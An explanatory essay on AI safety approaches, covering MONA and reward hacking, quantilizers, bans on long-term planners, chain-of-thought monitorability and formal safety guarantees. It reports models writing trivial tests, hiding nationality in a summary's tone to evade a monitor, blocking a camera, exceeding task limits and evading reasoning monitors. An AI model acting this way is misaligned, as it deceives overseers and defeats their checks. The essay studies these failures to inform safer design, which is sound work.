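The claim that bounded services could collude is still mostly theoretical. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that their developers had meant to isolate from one another joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face, but these were general agents, not narrow services. Researchers could test for collusion directly by running the same components separately and together, with the same permissions, and checking whether a shared goal predicts the group's behaviour better than the components' assigned tasks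 do. Repeating the test with narrow models instead of general ones would show whether Drexler's original design, which developers have largely abandoned, was safer.

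## Limits on planning ahead and on optimisation

Drexler's services are meant to be safe because people give each one a small job. Developers could instead build a general agent and restrain it. They could shorten its planning horizon by training it to pursue only near-term results, or they could limit how hard it searches for the best action.

### Short planning horizons

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop, and training rewards it for the shop's profit. Honest selling earns £1,000 a day. The agent could instead spend 30 days breaking into other companies' computers, earning nothing, and then make £10,000 a day by fraud. Over 60 days, honest selling earns £60,000 and the scheme earns £300,000, so training on 60-day profits favours the scheme. Training on each day's profit favours honest selling, because the scheme earns nothing for the first 30 days.

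A short horizon also weakens instrumental goals. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that a reward-maximising agent does best, if it can, by seizing control of whatever delivers its reward and then preserving itself so that the reward continues. An agent that cares only about today's reward might still seize that control, but it would gain nothing from still running tomorrow.

Now suppose the shop has stored the card details of 2,000 customers. Charging each card £50 without permission would bring in £100,000 the same day, so training on each day's profit favours the theft. The short horizon makes this worse, because the refunds, fines and loss of customers would all come later, and an agent trained on 60-day profits would at least take them into account. A short horizon therefore protects people from schemes that need investment first, but not from harm that is profitable the same day.

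The shop's agent would also never order new stock, since stock costs money today and sells next week. Most useful work similarly takes effort now and brings results later, so a short horizon alone would make an agent nearly useless for it.

### How MONA changes the reward

*MONA*, a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to keep the short horizon and still get useful plans. The title stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer, which may be a person or another AI system, estimates how much each action will help later on, and training adds this estimate to the action's reward. The shop's agent would learn to order stock because the overseer approves of it.

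Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

r<sub>i</sub> + γr<sub>i+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>i+2</sub> + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA credits the same action with

r<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub>,

where A<sub>i</sub> is the overseer's approval, given without seeing what the action leads to.

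MONA is aimed at *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that would not be enough separately. Under MONA, the first step of such a hack earns credit only if it looks useful to the overseer. An overseer who sees no point in the step will therefore give it no credit, even without recognising it as part of a hack.

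### Easy tests, coded loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. The first two environments each had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for thoroughness. The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the programming score. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, and the model's program passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are easy. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits writing thorough tests with 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 and writing easy tests with 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, so the model learns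 to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.09, so it doesn't train the model to favour easy tests.

The models behaved accordingly in ten training runs of each kind. The ordinarily trained models learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and got high rewards for programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models got lower rewards but wrote better programs. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

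In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could reach an accuracy of about 70% at best.

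The ordinary models scored above that limit while rarely triggering the monitor, because they encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the summary was favourable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". The researchers then changed only her nationality, to English, and the summary became unfavourable, citing "very little disposable income". The MONA models scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference to their decisions.

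The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. This makes the result weaker evidence that models learn to evade monitors, but it doesn't affect the comparison with MONA.

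The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver two. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 30, the agent scores 0.90 with the intended route and 1.70 with the hack.

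Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from data that the DeepMind group released for a version with a neural network:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures come from the original training runs, not from an independent replication. The approval in this environment was also unusually good. The researchers calculated it from an agent that already behaved as intended, so MONA only had to follow advice that was always right. When they added errors to the approval in a simpler version of the environment, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it did the task without hacking, but at longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

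Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game and expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach its two bidders to collude. The bidders tried colluding, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal that they could afford to pay a lot, but they always went back to competing. The researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up. Whatever the reason, ordinary training does not always produce a multi-step hack when one would earn more reward.

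### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection works only if the overseer doesn't use actual results to decide what to approve. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used that decision's score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

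Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts whether the step will help the agent, without watching what it does next | The overseer may be persuaded by a bad step |
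| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a hack and report only that the reward will be high |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Waits for the real result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

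The first two experiments used the second method, which has a serious drawback in that the agent still gains by making a step look better than it is. Letting the agent explain its steps could help the overseer make a better-informed judgement, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes such hacks more likely. Yudkowsky raised the same problem about tools that choose their explanations for their effect on the reader.

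Outside a toy environment, developers have no perfect source of approval, so they would have to train a model to supply the approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two small models, one that predicted whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and one that predicted whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

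Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. If that is right, the absence of hacking isn't reassuring either, because an agent that usually fails to deliver one box is unlikely to block a camera and deliver two. Longer runs could show whether hacking returns as the agent becomes competent.

### What MONA gives up

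A MONA agent almost always earns less reward than an ordinary one, since training does not aim at total reward. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, but some would have come from good strategies that no overseer would have thought of. For example, "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it.

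The agent need not lose all the benefit of planning ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals how well an expert would be expected to do by taking over after it, the agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent picks the best next step assuming the expert will finish the job, and that step can't be worse than the one the expert would have taken. With perfect approval, MONA would find the best possible strategy.

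*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that the harm they could do was limited. It advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned against training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning to satisfy the monitor. For example, an agent that earns money by emailing ransomware might learn to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because an overseer would see no reason to compress the code.

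The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could recognise the inputs in its own tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem. The harm a single step can do depends on how large the designers make it. An overseer can check a step that is one line of a spreadsheet, but if a step launches a 5,000-line program that runs for months, the program can contain an entire scheme, and the limited planning horizon offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step too small to do unacceptable damage, though they concede that this may be very restrictive for a strongly superhuman agent.

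MONA does not guarantee that an agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The agent might take the first step because it looks good for some other reason, then find that the second step earns reward. It might also have picked up goals elsewhere, for instance from pretraining on human writing. MONA only removes the reward for setting up a hack, though in these experiments that was enough to prevent multi-step hacks.

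### Sampling from the best ordinary actions

*Quantilizers* limit how hard an agent optimises rather than how far ahead it looks. Jessica Taylor proposed them while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. The designers choose a distribution of actions that they trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely people are to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

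Suppose a firm wants a profitable trading plan, and its traders would choose with equal probability among 10,000 plans. Only the most profitable plan would crash the market. The traders would pick it with probability 0.0001. An agent that maximises profit would pick it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it would crash the market with probability 0.01.

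The same limit holds for any trusted distribution. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted distribution gives to action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Those inside keep their relative weights, but their probabilities now have to sum to 1 instead of q, so each becomes 1/q times as large. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

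If h(a) is the harm that action a would do, and h(a) is never negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01 and a base harm of 0.0001, the limit is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, as in the trading example. That example is the worst case because all the harm lies within the top 1% of plans. If the plan that crashes the market were unprofitable, the quantilizer would never pick it.

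Developers already do something similar when they have a language model write 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The same limit applies, because an answer can be kept only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the chance that the model would give that answer if it wrote only one.

The bound is useful only if the base harm is extremely small. To keep the probability of catastrophe below one in a million with q = 0.01, the trusted distribution would have to cause a catastrophe less than once in 100 million uses, and no record of human behaviour is long enough to confirm that. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that q and the distribution are hard to choose correctly.

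### When the quantilizer chooses repeatedly

An agent usually takes many actions. If it quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each step can make a harmful choice up to 1/q times as likely, so a harmful sequence can become up to (1/q)<sup>T</sup> times as likely. With q = 0.01, that factor is 100 for one step, 10,000 for two and a million for three.

A clerk might have a 1% chance of copying a list of customers' passwords and, after copying it, a 1% chance of using it to steal. The probability of theft is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if copying the list is the highest-scoring 1% of actions at the first step, and stealing is the highest-scoring 1% at the second, a 0.01-quantilizer steals every time. The bound on the probability of theft is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so it gives no protection.

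The bound weakens much more slowly if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. If every step has a base harm of 0.0001 whatever happened before, each adds at most 0.01, and ten steps add at most 0.10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to decisions with many steps. But the assumption excludes both the clerk's case and the schemes that MONA targets, where an earlier step is harmful only because of a later one.

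Designers could instead quantilize once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the plan is. The agent would lose some performance, because choosing from the top 1% at each of two steps roughly amounts to choosing from the top 0.01% of two-step plans. Designers would also need a trusted distribution of complete plans, which they could get by recording people at work, but only if people have done the whole job before.

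### Quantilizers in practice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games. In each, the score the agent could see differed from the one the designer cared about. In Mountain Car, for example, the aim was to drive over a hill to the finishing line, but the visible score rewarded being far to the right. Carey kept only the top fraction of recorded human games by visible score and trained a network to imitate them.

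Agents that maximised the visible score did badly on the real one in all three games. In one, the car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finishing line. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did slightly worse than imitation. This is disappointing, because a quantilizer is worth the extra risk only if it is more useful than the trusted distribution it starts from, but three games are limited evidence.

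Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if unscored effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the traders' plans do unscored good worth 100 and half do unscored damage worth 100. On average, the traders do no net damage. But if the damaging plans are the more profitable half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from those and does damage worth 100 every time. When unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

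### Goals that are merely "good enough"

A simpler restraint would be to give the agent a goal it can meet and let it stop once it does. A system that accepts any action above a set threshold is called a *satisficer*. Suppose a school asks one for a plan with at least a 95% chance of delivering 1,000 chairs by Friday. Hiring three workshops has a 96% chance of success, and seizing control of every furniture factory in the country has a 99.9% chance. Both plans meet the threshold, so the school could get either one, depending on the order in which the system searches.

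Capping the goal doesn't solve the problem. If the agent gets full marks for 1,000 chairs and nothing for extra ones, but still maximises its expected marks, it will seize the factories to raise its chance of success from 96% to 99.9%.

MIRI points out that a satisficer might also build a maximiser, since a maximiser would meet almost any threshold. A quantilizer has some protection against both failures because it takes into account how ordinary an action is. If people would seize the factories in one of every million such requests, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one of every 10,000. If people hardly ever handed a job over to a maximiser, the quantilizer would seldom do so either. That condition was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now, when engineers routinely hand jobs to AI agents. A distribution based on what those engineers do would treat delegation as ordinary.

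### Should anybody build long-term planners?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (*Science*, 2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning. They think tests are unlikely to uncover these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that developers should not be permitted to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

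Testing might fail because an agent that realises it has no real chance to escape human control during a test has a reason to behave well until it gets one. A test that does give it a real chance is itself dangerous. Weaker agents don't raise this problem, because they may not recognise a test and could do little damage if they misbehaved.

This argument shows only that a good test result would be weak evidence of safety. Whether the agent is dangerous depends on whether the argument about instrumental goals is right, and whether it can bridge the gap Thorstad identified between power being useful and agents pursuing it at humanity's expense. Someone who doubts the argument about instrumental goals will think a ban would sacrifice too much, especially because many customers want systems that can do long tasks.

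Tests can also reveal something about an agent's goals without giving it a chance to escape. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed. A more capable agent might realise that researchers had planted the beliefs, so this result doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues. But it does suggest that "untestable" is a matter of degree and that better tests could work on more capable agents.

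A ban would also need a definition of "sufficiently capable". Regulators might set a threshold for the computing power used in training. *Position* (2025), which raises the same concern about advanced planners, argues that such thresholds miss abilities a system gains from extra computing while it runs, and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

"Long-term planning" is no easier to define. Training rewards a MONA agent only for its next step, but the agent might still carry out a year-long project because its overseer approved each step with the whole year in mind. An agent trained on the project's final result might do the same work in the same order. A regulator who wanted to allow the first agent and forbid the second would have to inspect how their developers trained them, since the two could behave identically in every test.

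## Systems whose reasoning can be read or verified

Two agents can behave identically in every test and still reach their decisions in different ways. Some researchers therefore propose making advanced AI safer by letting people read its reasoning, or by proving that its actions stay within set limits. The system's goals, intelligence and affordances stay the same.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

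Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a stack of layers, each doing a little more of the computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass.

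Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation that needs 1,000 steps in sequence. One pass through the model covers at most 100 steps, so the model needs at least ten passes and must carry its results forward in text at least nine times. Anyone who reads that text will see part of the calculation. But a 50-step calculation fits inside a single pass and may leave no trace in the text.

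Korbak and colleagues conclude that Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about how models write after pretraining on human text. A model could in principle come to use words in ways that nobody else understands. Even if both claims hold, the text may leave out some of the reasoning people most want to see, because the model may be able to do it within its layers without writing it out.

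It is also unclear whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that involve planning ahead, such as a system copying its own weights to another computer. They are less confident that this holds for systems people already trust with important work, where a single action might be enough to cause such harm.

### Reasoning without words

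Written reasoning is slow because every token takes another pass through the network. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason in "continuous thoughts" instead. A continuous thought is a list of numbers from the network's internal activity, which the model takes as its next input without converting it into a word.

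Coconut replaces written steps in stages. If the problem is how many eggs are left in three boxes of 12 after five break, the model first learns to write "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", then the answer. In the next stage, a continuous thought replaces the first step, and training scores the model on the second step and the answer. In the last stage, continuous thoughts replace both steps, and the model writes only "31". Training scores the text that follows the continuous thoughts but never checks a thought against the step it replaced, so nobody can assume that the first continuous thought means 36.

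Writing the first step might take five tokens, and so five passes, while a continuous thought would take only one. But the continuous thought can lose precision. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that a model that writes its steps commits to one path, which allows precise computation but risks early missteps. Once the model has written 36, later steps can use that exact number, but if it has written 35 by mistake, it will probably get the answer wrong.

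Recurrent-depth models, also called looped Transformers, are a less extreme change. They run the same block of layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model ran its whole stack four times, it could do 400 steps per token and would need the text only twice in the 1,000-step calculation. With ten loops, it wouldn't need the text at all.

| Design | What people can read | What stays inside the network |
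|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Proposed reasons and their probabilities | How the Predictor arrives at the probabilities |
| Transformer with a chain of thought | The steps it writes | Whatever fits between one token and the next |
| Recurrent-depth model | The steps it writes, possibly fewer | More between tokens with every loop |
| Coconut | The answer and any steps still in words | The continuous thoughts |

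Estimates of what looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that looped Transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, though he doesn't name the studies. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, repeats an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many weights. This is a different kind of gain because it saves memory but adds computation.

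### How much deeper is Astra?

The question became practical in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. Kahn's claim that a looped model produces no text except its final answer would be alarming if true, but it seems to be mistaken. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may an ordinary model when developers make it larger.

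Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is only partly reassuring, because an experiment cited in the LessWrong post suggests that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times as long. The post's author warns that the experiment had several confounders, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

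Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that the number of loops could be an adjustable setting that OpenAI has kept low for now. If the model works well with more loops, the company could make its reasoning less readable without building a new model. The post's literature summary, which an AI wrote and the author had mostly not checked, suggests that the largest published looped model uses only two loops, although an earlier and smaller one averaged 32. Using many loops may therefore not be worth the extra computation, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this holds for a model of Astra's size.

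### Goals and plans in ordinary language

Software around a model can make more of an agent's reasoning readable. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discusses language agents, which are language models run in a loop that keeps their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. In one experiment, such agents played the residents of a simulated town called Smallville. One resident, Sam Moore, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading people to vote for him. Anyone who opened his file could have read his goal and plans.

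Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If developers can build AI that plans as well as people do across many fields, they can build it as a language agent.
2. Giving an agent its goal in words avoids the mistakes people make when they turn the goal into a mathematical reward.
3. A goal in words keeps its meaning in unfamiliar situations.
4. People can read the agent's goals and plans, so they can find and disable one that starts to seek power.
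5. Language agents therefore make a catastrophe from misalignment much less likely.

To support the second premise, they cite an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick over instead. A language model would not interpret "put the red brick on the blue one" that way. For the third premise, they cite an agent that learned to open chests with keys and kept collecting keys in a place with few chests. A language agent would infer that spare keys are useless.

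Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the effect using the last four premises of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith's own probabilities, given that human-level AI arrives, multiply to

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

If language agents cut the first and third numbers to a tenth and the second to half, the result is

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005.

With gentler cuts of 50% and 25%, it is about 0.019. The lowest figure holds only if nearly everybody builds language agents. If a fifth of all systems were of another kind and kept their share of the original 10%, they alone would contribute 2%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to spread because they are capable and easy to use, but concede that other agents may do better at tasks that need practical know-how or experimentation. Kirk-Giannini also stressed in a reply to a critic that the claim covers misalignment, not misuse.

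The second and third premises contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and developers have since combined the two. Today's agents get their goals in words, but the underlying model has usually had a lot of outcome-based training, which can give it goals that nobody wrote down. A model can also understand a written limit and ignore it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them. It did so much less when researchers told it that anything they had not listed was off limits, so better wording helped, as the second premise would predict.

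Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a model with secret goals. They thought it would have trouble pursuing them, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and because it could keep a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's readable memory. The argument about memory still has some force, but the first argument fails if developers train the model in the same kind of loop it will later run in.

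### How complete is the written reasoning?

The fourth premise also requires the text to reflect what the model is doing. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the question, such as a user's guess at the answer, could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which would then argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same errors when they tried to replicate the result. The first reply is weak, since agents read emails and web pages full of other people's opinions. Against the second, Korbak and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 to support the view that chains of thought are still incomplete.

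An incomplete record can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. For example, if a monitor that sees only actions catches half of all misbehaviour, and reading the reasoning catches 60% of the rest, the two together would catch 80%. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

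But finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding something. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring alone is not strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

### Monitorability can be lost

OpenAI's researchers define *monitorability* as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on both architecture and training. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that monitorability was fragile. More outcome-based training might lead models away from readable English, because it rewards right answers however the model reaches them. Rewarding the reasoning itself for looking good might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers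 measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declined during training.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a model's chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning that leads to the answer). A long, clear explanation that leaves out the deciding consideration is legible but has poor coverage.

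Another measure is *controllability*, the share of cases in which a model can change its written reasoning when told to. A low score is good because it suggests the text is hard to disguise. In March 2026, most of the 13 or more models in a study by OpenAI and several universities scored below 10%, and reinforcement learning lowered the scores, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

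Six months later they were much worse. Financial Express gives these figures from OpenAI's report on Astra, for reasoning of similar length:

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed sabotage in tests. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This may reflect better behaviour, but the drop is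 harder to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor.

Pachocki said in September that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. In November, however, an OpenAI study he helped supervise, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does making the pretrained model better at predicting text. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced it, so the effect may depend on the details of the training.

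Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, though they call their measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

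Developers can keep some monitorability by using more computing power. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power for the same result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal problems but can't prove there are none. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, just as builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations have to meet strict safety standards. They argue that tests alone are not enough, because testers can miss faults and conditions change. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. About a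 quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their guarantee needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world and what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

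Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a village's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, the pump can add up to 10 an hour, and the village uses between 2 and 6. If x is the present level, u the amount pumped and d the amount used, the world model is

next level = x + u − d, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 10 and 2 ≤ d ≤ 6.

The specification is that the level must be between 20 and 100 at the end of every hour. The verifier considers the worst cases. The highest demand must not take the level below 20, so x + u − 6 ≥ 20. The lowest must not let the tank overflow, so x + u − 2 ≤ 100. Together these give

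26 − x ≤ u ≤ 102 − x.

When the tank's level is 22, the pump must add at least 4, and when it is 97, the pump may add at most 5. At every level from 20 to 100, the pump can deliver an amount within the limits for that level. If a simple filter corrects any order outside those limits, a tank that starts in the safe range stays there, whatever the AI orders. This holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands. The proof covers every possible sequence of demand, which no series of tests could do.

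The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of a violation. If demand exceeds 6 in one hour out of 100,000, the verifier can't prove that the tank is always safe, but it can prove that the probability of a violation within a year is at most 8,760 / 100,000, or about 9%, since a year has 8,760 hours.

### Modelling the world and specifying harm

A proof covers only what is in the world model. If a pipe bursts and drains 30 cubic metres in an hour, a tank holding 35 falls to 15 even with the pump at full power. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about demand was false. Dalrymple and colleagues ask designers to overestimate possible effects where feasible, but this can make a guarantee impossible. If the model allows demand of 12 cubic metres every hour, more than the pump can supply, no controller can guarantee the level, so the verifier will not certify any controller.

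Engineers can measure a village's demand for water, but the world model for an AI that advises a government would have to include how ministers, voters and other countries respond to the advice. This is because Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. People can also trust the guarantee only as much as they trust that model. If the verifier limits the risk to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be close to 1%.

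The specification can omit things as well. Nothing in the example requires the water to be clean, so an AI that filled the tank from a polluted river would satisfy the specification. Designers can add a rule about clean water, but they can't list everything people care about. A general rule against actions that might injure someone would stop an AI from dispatching ambulances, since ambulances sometimes crash. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They suggest using definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

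Scientist AI's guardrail, from the same family of approaches, has both problems too, because it needs a definition of harm and a Predictor that recognises the relevant dangers. Writing the proofs may be the easier part. Mowshowitz mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that somebody produced with the AI model Claude in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. If the claim holds up, AI systems could probably write proofs for far more complicated controllers than the one in the village, though people would still have to decide what to prove.

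## Competitive pressure towards agents

Every design described so far makes the world safer only where people use it instead of an ordinary agent. Gwern, who writes essays on AI and statistics, expects most people to choose agents, for two reasons. Agents are worth more to their owners because they act. They also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to compute, look up and learn from. If the second reason is right, even a company that only wants good answers has a reason to train an agent.

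### What a reviewer costs

Gwern argues that advice is usually a substitute for the result people want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination. His best commercial example is YouTube, which switched from a recommender that predicted which video a user would watch next to one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system chose videos for their effect on the viewer. The lead researcher said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos, and called the change the site's largest single improvement in two years.

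A person who has to approve each action also takes time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share h of the original time and AI does the rest s times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

With h = 0.5, this can never exceed 2, however fast the AI becomes. Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to draft and 30 minutes to check:

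| Speed of drafting | Time per report | Reviewer's share of the time | Increase in output from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 60 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 91% | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 99% | 101 times |

When drafting goes from 10 to 100 times the original speed, a firm that keeps its reviewer produces only 9% more reports, while a firm without one produces ten times as many. The pressure to remove the reviewer therefore grows as AI improves.

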